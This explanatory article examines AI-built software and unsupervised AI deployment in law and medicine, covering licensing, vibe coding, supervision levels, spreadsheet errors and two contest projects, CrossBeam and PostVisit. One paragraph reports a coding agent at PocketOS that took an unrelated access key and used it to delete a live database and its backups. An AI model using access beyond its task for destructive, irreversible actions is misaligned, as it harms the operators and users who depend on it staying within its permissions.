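# AI in law and medicine: software built by domain experts and the risks of unsupervised deployment

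## Licensed work, AI-built software and what "unsupervised" means

In most countries, a person needs a licence to prescribe drugs or argue a client's case in court, and a regulator can take that licence away. Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects this arrangement in two ways. Lawyers, doctors and other domain experts (people with training and experience in a field, whatever their skill in programming) can have an AI system write software for them without a programmer. Some AI services also do work that used to need a licensed professional, such as renewing a prescription. The same product often involves both, as when a lawyer builds a program that writes to debtors for members of the public.

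### Why the professions have licences

A patient usually cannot tell a good doctor from a bad one before treatment, and often cannot afterwards either. This was the basis for the U.S. Supreme Court's January 1889 decision in *Dent v. West Virginia*. Dent had practised medicine since 1876 and held a diploma from a Cincinnati college, but the state's Board of Health did not regard the college as reputable and refused Dent a certificate. After being convicted and fined fifty dollars for practising without one, Dent argued that the state had taken away an established livelihood without due process of law. The Court rejected this argument, reasoning that anyone may need a physician but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a physician has, so the public must rely on a licence from a body competent to judge. It added that a state may set further conditions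 as medical knowledge grows.

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a fuller account in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963). Buyers of most goods learn from their own or other people's experience, but severe illness offers too few chances to do so. Recovery is unpredictable even under good care, and the physician knows far more than the patient about a treatment's likely effects. If patients could judge quality for themselves, Arrow pointed out, licensing would be superfluous at best, because nobody would buy from the people it excludes. A 2015 White House report was sceptical about the spread of licences to other trades but, as the Center for Health Journalism's *License Overdrive* notes, still used doctors and other health professionals as its main examples of justified licensing.

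Licensing also restricts supply, which raises the price of care, and it bars everyone else from any part of medical practice. As a result, Arrow wrote, physicians may spend expensive hours on tasks, such as immunisation, that need only a small fraction of their training. Repeat prescriptions and letters about small debts are similar tasks, and AI services have started with them.

A licence also ties the work to a named person. A client who loses money through a lawyer's carelessness can sue, and can complain to a regulator with the power to end the lawyer's career, a penalty that software can't face. The American Medical Association, the main professional body of American doctors, took up the question of whether AI can be licensed in November 2026. The headline of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* ends with the words "Not AI".

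How much work needs a licence varies by profession and country. In England and Wales, the law restricts only six kinds of legal work to authorised people, including appearing before a court and conducting litigation. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers there, lists them in *Reserved Legal Activities*. Outside that list, many people and firms lawfully give legal advice and draft documents without any regulation of that work, according to the Board's *Mapping unregulated legal services*. Will-writers, for example, need not show any training or any proper way of handling complaints, as the Board's *Reviewing the scope of regulation* points out. Their mistakes can still do harm, because an error in a will tends to come to light after the person who could have corrected it has died.

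### Language models, coding agents and vibe coding

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or fragment of a word, comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The model answers a question by predicting one word or fragment, adding it to the text, and repeating until the answer is complete. This procedure does not itself check whether a sentence is true, which is one reason models produce hallucinations, or false content presented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist.

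Program code is also text, so a language model can write it. A coding agent is an AI system that can run and correct the code as well. Suppose a lawyer asks a coding agent for a web page where clients upload an unpaid invoice and get back a letter demanding payment. The model writes the files, and the agent runs them and sends any error message back to the model. The model corrects the code, and the cycle repeats until the program works. The lawyer tries the page, asks for changes in ordinary English, and never has to open a file.

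GitHub's Copilot, an early tool for writing code with a language model, dates from June 2021, but for some years such tools favoured people who could program. In Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard recalls often getting stuck with them on problems that a better coder could easily have solved. With a recent version of Claude Code, a coding agent from the company Anthropic, Béchard built several websites and got past each problem by describing it in words. This is good evidence that a non-programmer can now produce something that works on the screen, but it doesn't show whether the underlying code is sound, because Béchard had no need to look at it.

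Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted. Karpathy described accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he would ask for random changes until the bug went away. The idea was to "forget that the code even exists", and he recommended it for little more than throwaway weekend projects.

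"Vibe coding" first described weekend projects, but many people now apply it to any programming with AI. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, argues for keeping the narrower sense, which is building software by instructing an AI without reading the code it writes. This is also the more useful sense for law and medicine. Many professional programmers let AI write all their code but still review it and care about its structure, which Fowler calls "agentic programming". Fowler considers vibe coding best for disposable software whose few users understand the risks, and warns against it where software has many users or access to sensitive information. That warning covers software with access to client files or patient records.

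### Checking the code and checking the output

Software that does professional work can fail in two different ways, and a person who would notice one will often miss the other. For example, a plumber uploads an invoice for £6,000 to the lawyer's page for debt letters, and the program produces a letter that gives the customer fourteen days to pay £6,000.

The fault may be in the code. For example, the program might store every invoice at a web address that anyone can open. The letters would look perfect, so a lawyer could read a thousand of them without discovering the leak. Finding it takes a code review, in which a competent engineer checks how the software works, including its security.

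Or the fault may be in the professional judgement. Perhaps the customer has already paid £2,000, or the debt is too old to enforce. An engineer could check every line of the program, find it sound, and have no idea that the letter was wrong in law. Some errors are visible to both the engineer and the lawyer. If the program miscalculates interest, the engineer may see it in the formula and the lawyer in the total.

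A service can therefore have both checks, one of them, or neither. A doctor who vibe-codes a tool for personal use and reads everything it produces checks the output but not the code. A software company with good engineers and no lawyers may check only the code. The builder's expertise does not count as a check on the output. A lawyer who designs a debt letter has thought hard about debt letters in general, but has not read the plumber's letter.

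A useful code review covers what the software, and the agent that builds it, can access, as well as the code itself. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software holds reservations for car rental companies. A coding agent working on a routine task ran into a problem with a credential, found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. In nine seconds the company lost its live database and its backups, which the hosting provider kept in the same volume. Boran blames vibe coding, which seems only partly right. The founder had created the key for another purpose without understanding how much it permitted, and someone who read the program line by line might still have missed that.

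### Levels of supervision

Output can be supervised more or less strictly. The strictest form is advance review, in which a qualified professional checks each output before it takes effect. The lawyer compares the plumber's letter with the invoice and the payment record, notices the £2,000, and corrects the demand to £4,000 before sending it. This limits the number of letters to what the lawyer has time to read. The check also depends on the lawyer's attention, and people tend to accept a machine's answer when they should question it, which researchers call automation bias.

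Under later review, the letters go out at once and the lawyer reads all or a sample of them afterwards. By then the plumber's customer has a demand for £2,000 too much. The lawyer can withdraw it and apologise, but later customers benefit more because the lawyer can have the software repaired. Sampling is good at catching common errors but often misses rare ones. If one letter in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no wrong letters (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). The lawyer would have to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Missing an error, or finding it late, matters more when the harm is hard to reverse, and a week of the wrong tablets is harder to undo than a mistaken letter.

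Escalation rules send a case to a lawyer when, for example, the claim exceeds £10,000, the customer has disputed the debt, or the invoice is more than six years old, which is the usual English time limit for suing on a contract. The lawyer can then step in before the letter goes out, while all other letters go out without a lawyer's involvement. These rules catch difficulties that their designer foresaw and that show up in the data. They would miss the plumber's case because the plumber uploaded only the invoice, so the file doesn't mention the £2,000.

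With no supervision at all, the letter goes straight from the program to the customer. The customer may well remember paying £2,000, but is unlikely to know whether the rest of the debt is enforceable. A member of the public then has to judge professional work, which is what licensing was meant to avoid.

Unsupervised deployment means real use in which outputs take effect without advance review by a qualified professional. This includes services whose outputs are reviewed only later, and services that rely on escalation, except for the cases a professional sees first. A company can truthfully advertise that lawyers monitor its system even if no lawyer has seen the letter a particular customer received. Services also move between levels of supervision, sometimes under a regulatory sandbox, in which a government suspends certain rules so that a company can test a product under agreed conditions.

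The law does not always require the strictest supervision. The Legal Services Board describes the conduct of litigation as issuing, commencing, prosecuting and defending court proceedings. A letter that asks for payment before court proceedings begin appears to fall outside that description, so the plumber's letter probably needs no lawyer in England and Wales.

In medicine, the debate is over whether advance review should remain the norm. The American Medical Association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* sets out new policies from June 2026, under which AI should assist physicians and not decide autonomously. Two months later, the association's own journal, *JAMA*, published an opinion piece taking the opposite side. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argued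 that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatment, and that keeping a human in the loop may make outcomes worse. They expected autonomous systems to be ready for some medical work, perhaps much of it, by 2030.

John Whyte, the association's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. That may be so, but it does not address the point about outcomes, and the association represents people with a stake in the answer. The *JAMA* article offers a forecast, which does not show which tasks a clinic could safely hand over today. It also calls for urgent work on liability, and Owens found the question of who would answer for an AI's errors still largely open.

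### How many lawyers and doctors use AI

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Nearly 1,700 physicians responded in January and February, according to Fierce Healthcare (2026), and they used AI most often to summarise research and document care. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) draws on more than 700 responses. Such figures count occasional and daily users together and do not measure how carefully anyone checks the results.

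Clients may not know that AI had any part in their case. The Law Gazette reported on a 2026 survey in the UK and Ireland by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. It found that 89% of the legal professionals surveyed used AI tools, but only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer telling them about it.

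## The argument that domain experts should build the software

Lawyers and doctors know what a tool in their field must do, but much of that knowledge is lost when they explain it to programmers. AI has now made code easy enough to write that these experts can manage without programmers. Supporters of expert-built software conclude that experts are now the best people to build the tools they need.

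A debt lawyer knows that a customer who has complained about a plumber's work needs a different letter from one who forgot to pay. A programmer who has never handled such a dispute may not think to ask about complaints, and the lawyer may not think to mention them. A lawyer who builds the program with a coding agent can notice the omission while testing it and fix it the same afternoon.

### Sticky information

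The theory behind this comes from *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) by Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT. He defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends partly on the recipient. A lawyer can explain a debt letter more easily to a programmer who once worked in a law firm. The costs can be large even when both sides cooperate fully. The economist David Teece studied 26 international technology transfers and found that passing on the know-how took between 2% and 59% of the total budget, and 19% on average.

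When a problem needs sticky information from two places, the work tends to move back and forth between them. A Danish bakery that developed a frozen cake for a British supermarket chain sent five revised versions over three months, because only the British could judge the cake and only the Danes knew how to change it. Software developers used to avoid such exchanges by agreeing a written specification with the users and then working alone, often for six months to two years. The software was too often late, over budget and "not what the customer wanted".

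Makers can also package their own knowledge and hand it over. Manufacturers of custom computer chips put what they knew about production into design software, and their customers then designed the circuits themselves. Von Hippel explained that it made sense to package the production knowledge because every customer needed it, whereas the facts about any one application were useful only once. Coding agents fit this pattern well. Millions of people can use the same knowledge of programming, but the way one clinic follows up missed blood tests matters only to that clinic.

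*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) applies von Hippel's framework to AI and describes this use of AI as a toolkit for users who innovate. It also describes AI systems that interview users about their needs at scale, and systems that try to supply both the needs and the solutions. Those two uses weaken the case for having experts build the software, since a software company could use them to learn what lawyers want without any lawyer building anything.

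Users were inventing things long before AI. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) brings together studies in which between 10% and nearly 40% of users had developed or modified products, although about half of the studies were not designed to give representative rates. Among 261 surgeons at German university clinics, the figure was 22%. Users also have a motive to make a product fit their own needs closely, whereas a custom manufacturer saves money by reusing parts and methods it already has, even where they suit the customer less well.

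The same book sets a limit on the argument. A user with a unique need is best off building their own product, but once enough users want the same thing, a manufacturer can spread the cost and supply it more cheaply. So a clinic might sensibly build its own system for chasing blood tests but buy its patient records system, because thousands of other clinics need one too. Cheaper programming does not remove this limit, because it also lowers the manufacturer's costs.

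### What happened with expert systems

AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s spent years trying to get knowledge out of specialists to build expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules collected from people in a field. The best-known medical example is MYCIN, which a Stanford team built to advise on infections and antibiotics. Under one of its rules, if a blood culture contained rod-shaped, gram-negative bacteria that grow without oxygen and probably entered through the gut, this was strong evidence, rated 0.9 out of 1, that they belonged to the group *Bacteroides*.

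A go-between called a knowledge engineer interviewed the doctors and wrote the rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, describes communication problems as inevitable in this process, because the engineer knew far less medicine than the doctor. Even the words that doctors used with a beginner were probably inadequate for hard cases. The team could not define the knowledge all at once, so the engineer changed some rules, reran old cases and discussed any problems with the expert, who then tried new cases until another problem appeared. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, called this work a "well-known and crucial bottleneck". The developers of CLOT, a program for diagnosing bleeding disorders, quickly got their first rules by questioning a third-year medical student and left it to an expert physician to refine them later.

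All of this supports the claim that knowledge gets lost when experts pass it to programmers. However, the MYCIN team also wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to help specialists add and correct rules more directly. The team considered the experiment highly successful, but the infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely. A doctor writing a new rule also sometimes needed to understand how MYCIN would use it, although the team had assumed that experts could ignore how the program combined its rules. A coding agent is much easier to talk to than TEIRESIAS was, but a lawyer who adds a rule about disputed debts may still need to know which other rules it affects.

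Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, pointed out another weakness of programs like MYCIN: they often did not specify the limits of their knowledge. A good specialist notices when a case lies outside their field and refers the patient to someone else. Escalation rules can make software do the same, but experts may find their own limits especially hard to write down.

### Cheap code and the printing press

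At a conference in June, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, compared AI's effect on software to the printing press's effect on books (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*). He said that before Gutenberg, only about a tenth of Europeans could read, and scribes employed by lords and kings did the writing. The press then made books a hundred times cheaper, and more literature appeared in fifty years than in the previous thousand. Cherny expects something similar for software, which until recently only about 50 million people could write. Munis (2026), in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*, quotes a bolder forecast from February, that "everyone codes" by the end of the year. Cherny works for Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and so profits from any such change.

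There is good evidence that some kinds of software have become very cheap to build. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) lists examples from medical journals. One researcher built a platform for analysing proteins with four prompts, in under ten minutes and for less than two dollars. A group of ophthalmologists used prompts alone to build a tool for planning laser eye surgery, based on data from 1,268 eyes, and validated it clinically. The winners of Anthropic's coding contests include a lawyer, who built CrossBeam, and a cardiologist, who built PostVisit.

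Alderson, in *A non-technical CFO is shipping better code than the agencies he hired*, describes a case closer to ordinary office work. For years, a finance chief had wanted a dashboard linking his company's systems. Two do-it-yourself tools could not handle the amount of data, and a specialist agency struggled to absorb what he knew about the business. With Claude Code, he built a version that seemed to Alderson "surprisingly bug-free". This is a single anecdote about a friend, but von Hippel's theory predicts the agency's difficulty.

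Cherny's claims are narrower than the headlines suggest. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he said coding is solved for "the kinds of coding that I do", on fairly small and simple codebases. The models still made mistakes on the much larger and more complicated codebases of customers such as NASA. By that standard, a reminder tool for one clinic is easy to build, but connecting it to a hospital's records system may not be. Cherny also told an interviewer in February that he still checked the code, especially when many people would run the program.

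The comparison with printing is weakest on literacy. People who learned to read could judge a pamphlet for themselves, but someone who vibe-codes still can't read the code and has to trust it, much as a lord who dictated to a scribe had to trust what the scribe wrote down.

### Rules that experts follow without knowing them

Experts often cannot state the rules they follow, a point von Hippel took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Few swimmers, for example, realise that they stay afloat partly because they never quite empty their lungs. Medical experts are generally unaware of the rules by which they reach a diagnosis. A doctor who cannot explain a rule to a programmer cannot explain it to a coding agent either, so removing the programmer will not help. This also changes what one can learn from MYCIN, because some of the missing knowledge may have been lost between doctor and engineer,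 but the doctors may never have expressed the rest.

Proponents usually reply that experts can recognise a wrong result even when they cannot state the rule behind it. Software developers were already relying on this ability in the 1980s, when they began giving users rough working versions within weeks. Users tried these on their own data and discovered what they had forgotten to ask for. Coding agents shorten this process from weeks to hours.

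*Growing One's AI Tools* (Zhao, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a domain expert built and revised such software. Zhao, a conference interpreter with no training in programming, built a program that recognises and translates speech at live events, and logged eight weeks of use from late August. When a six-language forum began in September, the program could not identify which language someone was speaking, and Zhao added that feature before the forum ended. During a morning of very dense speech on 21 October, the median delay reached 2.5 seconds. Zhao changed how the program split sentences, and that afternoon the delay was 1.5 seconds.

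The repairs were real, and a software company would probably have taken weeks to make them. The gain in speed is less certain than it looks, because the median delay rose back to 2.0 seconds the next day, even though people were speaking slightly more slowly. Zhao also built the software, used it and analysed the results, and did not measure whether the interpreting itself improved.

More importantly, an interpreter notices a delay within seconds. Trial and error works well when the person who can fix mistakes sees them quickly. Errors in wills surface too late for that, and a patient who gets the wrong advice may go to another doctor instead of coming back. It helps if a lawyer tests the debt program on a hundred old cases before releasing it, but old cases reveal only the problems that someone noticed at the time. Zhao does not claim that the approach suits safety-critical components that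 need formal certification.

### What engineers know that experts may not

Even if experts could make everything they know explicit, they would be the best builders only if engineers had contributed little besides writing code. Cherny told Platformer that typing code used to take up perhaps half the working day, and that the rest was spent on users, planning and debugging.

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, lists questions that arise once a business depends on a program (*Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, 2026). Is customer data safe? What happens when another service the program relies on stops working? Could anyone else understand the program in two years? These questions do not come up in a demonstration, and Laycock says they do not come up during building either unless an experienced engineer is in the room. Laycock admits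 ignoring them too when building a first app.

A domain expert could ask a coding agent all these questions and would often get good answers, but would have to know to ask them. Alderson found that coding agents did not usually set up automated tests or well-planned access control unless the user asked. They did both fairly well when asked, but most non-technical users would not know what to ask for. This part of the problem may shrink as developers improve what their agents do by default.

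Professionals should recognize from their own fields that software requires specialist knowledge. In *You're Not Going to Vibe Code Your Own ERP*, Hopper reminds fellow finance specialists that outsiders don't use a chatbot to start filing annual reports, and that software is just as deep a specialty. Hopper still recommends vibe coding for prototypes and small tools. In *What you can't vibe code*, Brikman (2026) similarly advises against it for data storage, finance and security, where errors are serious enough that it makes sense to use mature software.

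Alqheedan and Alzughaibi use the term "comprehension abdication" for when a clinician cannot explain a program, foresee how it might fail or reliably change it. They add that builders may not notice when this happens to them. In a 2023 experiment they cite, people who wrote security-sensitive code with an AI assistant produced more vulnerabilities than a control group, yet rated their code as more secure. AI models have improved much since then, but a builder who never reads the code still has little basis for confidence in it. A Swiss medical practice that relied on such code exposed its patients' records.

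### The precedent of spreadsheets

Experts have been building software without programmers since spreadsheets became common in the 1980s. A workbook full of formulas is a program, and accountants, scientists and hospital managers have written millions of them. These programs often contain errors. In a 1987 experiment at IBM, Polly Brown and John Gould asked nine experienced users to create three spreadsheets each. The users were quite confident in their work, but 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii later pooled audits of spreadsheets in everyday use, which had found errors in 88% of the spreadsheets. The audits did not all count the same things as errors, so this figure is only a rough measure of how common errors were.

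In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, both leading experts, published a paper in which countries with public debt above 90% of national income had average growth of −0.1%. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained their spreadsheet and found that a formula left out five countries. He, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the average as 2.2%. The formula error explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the gap, and most of the rest came from disputed choices about which data to include and how to weight them. Anyone who read the formula carefully could have caught the missing countries, but questioning the weighting required an economist. Both problems lasted three years because nobody outside had looked at the file.

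Knowing a field does not teach a person the purely technical limits of software. In autumn 2020, Public Health England left 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests out of its daily figures, which delayed contact tracing. The agency was loading results into an old Excel format that holds only about 65,000 rows, and the extra results did not fit.

Given this history, supporters of vibe coding can fairly reply that spreadsheets already run many critical processes, and that people email them around with little control over who sees them. Alderson argues that web applications are much easier to secure if a company hosts them centrally and limits what data each can reach. For many offices, the realistic alternative to a vibe-coded program is another spreadsheet, and an AI model is probably less likely than a tired accountant to leave five rows out of a sum. But accountants can see the formulas they wrote,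 and a spreadsheet on one person's computer is harder for strangers to reach than a website.

### Can AI do the checking?

AI that can write code can also test and review it. According to Cherny, Anthropic has several copies of Claude with different personas examine each proposed change, and they catch "pretty much every bug". A human still approves the change, and Anthropic also runs scheduled automatic security scans. Lichtenberg comments that "pretty much" is an important qualification, and the description comes from the company that sells the tool. Even so, an expert who asks for this kind of review gets far more checking than most spreadsheets received, at a price a small practice can probably afford.

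AI review is best at finding faults that are visible in the code. It might well detect that anyone can open the stored invoices. It is less useful when the fault is in the expert's instructions. If the lawyer forgot to mention complaints, the program will ignore them and so may the tests, because the AI writes both from the same instructions. A model with some knowledge of debt law might flag the omission unprompted, but then the AI is supplying the legal knowledge as well as the code, and a lawyer needs to check it.

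### Who builds and who governs

Laycock proposes dividing the work: "Citizens build. Agents execute. Experts govern." Citizens here are people who are not engineers, such as a heart surgeon, and experts are experienced engineers. Engineers would provide the platforms, limits and working practices that let other people and their agents build safely, rather than building every feature themselves. Laycock rejects an arrangement in which people build whatever they like and then leave engineers to fix it.

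Thoughtworks sells engineering expertise, so Laycock has an interest in that expertise staying valuable, just as Cherny has an interest in cheap code. The proposal nevertheless addresses the weakest part of the case for expert builders, which is its reliance on lawyers or doctors knowing which technical questions to ask. It would be harder to apply in a practice of three doctors with no engineers. It also covers only the code, so a licensed professional would still have to decide whether the letters or prescriptions are right.

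Alqheedan and Alzughaibi have worked out a more detailed division for healthcare. They place each project in one of four tiers according to its riskiest feature, and the clinician does less of the building as the risk rises.

| Tier | Typical project | The clinician's part |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A personal study aid without patient data | Builds it alone |
| Yellow | A teaching app or dashboard with many users and no patient data | Builds it, with peer review and a security scan |
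| Orange | A tool that handles patient data | Builds it together with engineers |
| Red | A tool whose advice a clinician may act on without checking it independently | Sets out the requirements, and engineers write the code |

They have applied the scheme to four published tools but have not yet tested whether it makes software safer. The scheme fits the evidence from spreadsheets, where harmless and harmful errors looked alike to the people who made them. But in the red tier, the doctor must again explain medicine to programmers, and von Hippel and the MYCIN team found that knowledge gets lost in that step. The doctor could reduce the loss by vibe-coding a prototype to show what is needed before the engineers write the real software.

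Some hospital staff already build software under a formal procedure. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* (Wang and Aramburu Núñez) describes software that tracks the small radioactive seeds doctors implant to treat cancer. Medical physicists built it with AI, following a workflow that kept a physicist in charge throughout, and colleagues with minimal coding experience could later modify it. This is encouraging, but it is one institution's account of its own inventory system, and the software does not choose anyone's treatment.

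### Are professionals replacing the software they buy?

If domain experts were the best people to build software, one would expect them to buy less of it. In an EY survey reported in CFO Brew's *Senior leaders embrace vibe-coding*, 76% of senior executives at companies investing in AI called off-the-shelf software insufficient for their needs, and 91% said it was critical for organisations to develop their own with AI. These are opinions from companies already committed to AI, and they do not show how many have cancelled a software subscription.

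The best evidence on actual behaviour comes from accounting, and it points to a small change so far, well short of everyone coding by the end of the year. In July 2026, Accounting Today's *Vibe Coding and Its Discontents* (2026) referred to "a small but rising number of firms" that vibe-code a solution instead of going to a vendor. The same month, Gaetano (2026), in *Vendors aren't losing sleep over vibe-coding — yet*, described the effect on the market as small. In August, according to Gaetano's *Xerocon 2026*, Diya Jolly of Xero was not worried about competition from vibe coders, though Xero sells accounting software and has an interest in saying so.

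Investors have taken the threat more seriously. In March 2026, *Vibe coding your own enterprise apps is edgy business*, an article in the trade publication CIO, reported that software companies' share prices had fallen, partly over fears that customers would spend less on their products. The article said companies were only starting to build their own business software, although some had reportedly replaced their customer-record systems.

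The savings can look large in individual cases. Oliver's *Your $30K Software Has a $300K Blind Spot* describes a chief executive who wanted an audit platform. A vendor quoted $300,000 a year, so the executive built one with Claude and another tool for under $30,000. But the two prices cover different things, because a subscription normally includes maintenance and support. Oliver warns that the builder is often the only person who knows how such a tool works. If that person leaves, nobody at the firm will understand the software, and a client may discover a fault before the accountants who rely on it do.

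Lawyers may end up shaping their firms' software without having to maintain it. Bloomberg Government's commentary *Vibe Coding Empowers Lawyers to Influence AI Winners, Losers* calls a home-made tool "a temporary advantage at best", because most of the cost of software lies in maintaining it. It expects vendors to turn the successful experiments into products and sell them back to the firms. Manufacturers did much the same with the inventions of the windsurfers and other users von Hippel studied.

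## A lawyer and a cardiologist who won a coding contest

In February 2026, Anthropic marked the first anniversary of Claude Code with an online contest. More than 13,000 people applied for 500 places, according to SHACK15, the San Francisco venue that hosted the final. Applicants pitched an idea, and those accepted had seven days to turn it into a working demonstration and a video, using Opus 4.6, a new Claude model. Mike Brown, a personal injury lawyer in California, won with CrossBeam, which helps builders answer rejected applications for housing permits. Michał Nedoszytko, a cardiologist in Brussels, came third with PostVisit, which explains a medical consultation to the patient afterwards.

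According to Anthropic's *Meet the winners of our Built with Opus 4.6 Claude Code hackathon* (2026), four of the five winners were not professional developers. So people outside the software industry can build an impressive demonstration in a week. The results don't establish how often this happens, because only about one in 2,600 applicants won. Anthropic also sells the tool, helped choose the entrants and had Boris Cherny watch the presentations at the final.

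Presentation probably counted as well. Nedoszytko told the medical broadcaster ReachMD that Claude had suggested a line for his video about having done thousands of procedures, to give him more authority with the judges. He said he wouldn't normally talk that way. Anthropic's article quotes him saying almost the same line.

### How CrossBeam answers a rejected application

Brown got the idea from a friend who builds accessory dwelling units (ADUs), small second homes on a plot that already has a house. When a California city finds problems with an ADU application, it sends the builder a letter listing corrections, and the builder must address every item to get the permit. According to CrossBeam's website, *AI-Powered ADU Permit Review for California*, over 90% of applications need corrections, and a six-month delay costs $30,000. The friend had a letter from Placentia with 14 items, which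 his engineer took days to work through. CrossBeam took about 15 minutes and cost about $3.

The builder uploads the letter and the construction plans, which usually run 15 to 26 pages. CrossBeam splits the plans into one image per page. An AI agent then reads the letter and separates it into items. The agent has access to 28 files that set out California's ADU law, following the state's official handbook. It loads only the three to five files that apply to the type of plot, the type of construction, the procedure and any special circumstances.

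Next, the lead agent passes work to subagents, which are separate runs of the model with narrower tasks. Some search the web for the state and city rules behind each item. Others each look at a single page of the plans, which keeps the images large enough to read. Anthropic's system shrinks images to 2,000 pixels across if a conversation contains more than 20 of them, and at that size the small annotations on a plan 7,400 pixels wide are unreadable.

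CrossBeam then prompts the builder for missing facts, such as the size of the existing sewer pipe, and drafts a reply to the city, answering each item and citing the building codes. Cities can also use CrossBeam to draft correction letters for the applications they receive.

Anthropic attributes most rejections to paperwork, such as missing signatures and wrong code numbers. The problems in the Placentia letter were harder. CrossBeam could fix five of the 14 items itself, needed information from the builder for two, and classed six as work for a professional engineer. (The website does not account for the remaining item.) Escalating those six to an engineer is sensible. But the sample reply also contains calculations of sewer capacity and wind load, which a builder would normally want an engineer to take responsibility for.

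Qualified city staff check CrossBeam's reply before they issue a permit, but they do so on the city's behalf. Under California law, the largest side or rear setback a city can require for an ADU is four feet. If a city wrongly asked for six and CrossBeam revised its reply to comply, the city would have no reason to object, and the builder would lose two feet of buildable space.

Nobody checked the code that way. Brown told Claude Code what he wanted and had it write the tests too. "I didn't even read a line of code," he told Anthropic.

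### How accurate is it?

Brown's first version read every page of the plans, which took 35 minutes, and CrossBeam reports 95% accuracy for that method. Under time pressure during the contest, he switched to a version that read the letter first and then only the relevant pages, which cut the time to 10 to 15 minutes. The website has no accuracy figure for the faster method and no explanation of how he measured the 95%. That figure seems to describe how well the model read the plans, and a program that reads a plan perfectly can still apply the wrong rule to it.

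Seattle tested a rival product, CivCheck, more carefully. Between March and October 2025, the city had both CivCheck and its own staff review the same real applications, then compared the results. The City of Seattle (2026) reported that CivCheck was right 87% of the time about whether an application was complete. Any city considering CrossBeam could run the same test. Counting missed faults and false alarms separately would help, because a missed fault can let through an unsafe building, while a false alarm means another round of corrections for the builder.

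### A lawyer working outside his field

CrossBeam is an odd example of a domain expert building for his own field, because Brown's field is injury claims and he learned about permits from other people. Anthropic's *Listen first. Then, keep thinking* (2026), the listing for a conference talk by Brown, traces every feature of CrossBeam to a recorded conversation with a domain expert. Brown's role was therefore closer to that of the knowledge engineers who interviewed doctors for MYCIN. His legal training helped, since much of the work is finding the right rule and reading it closely. But CrossBeam mainly supports the claim that a determined outsider with a coding agent can now do the work of both the knowledge engineer and the programmer.

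The same listing describes Brown as having "zero coding background", which is true only in a narrow sense. In an April interview with the podcast Fringe Legal, Brown said he had worked in visual effects before law school. He later started a company that sold an AI note-taker to lawyers and hired a professional programmer. When the money ran out, he began changing the software himself with AI tools. He had also built a program that drafts demand letters and tested it on bundles of up to 1,500 documents. When he gave Claude Code one of his friend's blueprints in November 2025, it failed with an error. His experience with images helped him find a way to cut up the plans, and with Opus 4.6 the process ran without error on the second day of the contest.

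### Buena Park

The city most interested in CrossBeam is Buena Park, which has about 80,000 people and is near Los Angeles. It has four or five building staff and spends more than $250,000 a year on outside consultants. It needs to permit more than 8,900 homes by 2029 but permitted about 120 in 2024. On 20 April, Anthropic wrote that Buena Park was looking at adopting CrossBeam. Brown went further that month, telling Fringe Legal that he had a pilot programme there and was talking to other cities. Anthropic's conference listing refers to "production city pilots", in the plural.

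None of these accounts includes results. Buena Park has good reason to want help, but a city with so few staff also has little time to check the letters CrossBeam drafts. Reviewing every letter before it is sent will limit how much faster the city can work, and if staff start to skim, builders will receive some demands that no official has really considered.

In April, eight weeks after the contest, Brown was running the company alone and still not reading code. He told Fringe Legal that some of his earlier shortcuts were now causing him problems, and that he had learned to spend more time on planning. He asks a second AI model to describe what a plan would produce, then looks for anything he didn't intend. This is a good way for a non-programmer to catch misunderstandings, but it would not reveal a security fault in the finished code. Brown recommends that anyone who vibe-codes an app learn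 some security and read about SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to assess how companies protect customers' data. CrossBeam's website advertises support for more than 480 cities at the top, but lists extending its research to that many cities as future work at the bottom.

### How PostVisit explains a consultation

Patients often leave a consultation unsure what the doctor said, why they need a new drug or whether to fast before a scan. Many then ring the clinic. Nedoszytko had wanted for years to build something for these patients, and the contest gave him the opportunity.

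PostVisit records and transcribes the consultation with everyone's consent. Patients can add test results, other documents and data from a watch or phone. The system also draws on clinical guidelines, because Nedoszytko does not want a language model to make clinical judgements without medical evidence. An AI assistant then explains the diagnosis and treatment in plain language and answers questions.

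Some questions go back to the doctor. In Nedoszytko's example, a patient taking propranolol, a heart drug, feels unwell and wonders whether the drug is the cause. A second language model helps the doctor decide whether to see the patient again, reduce the dose or just reassure them.

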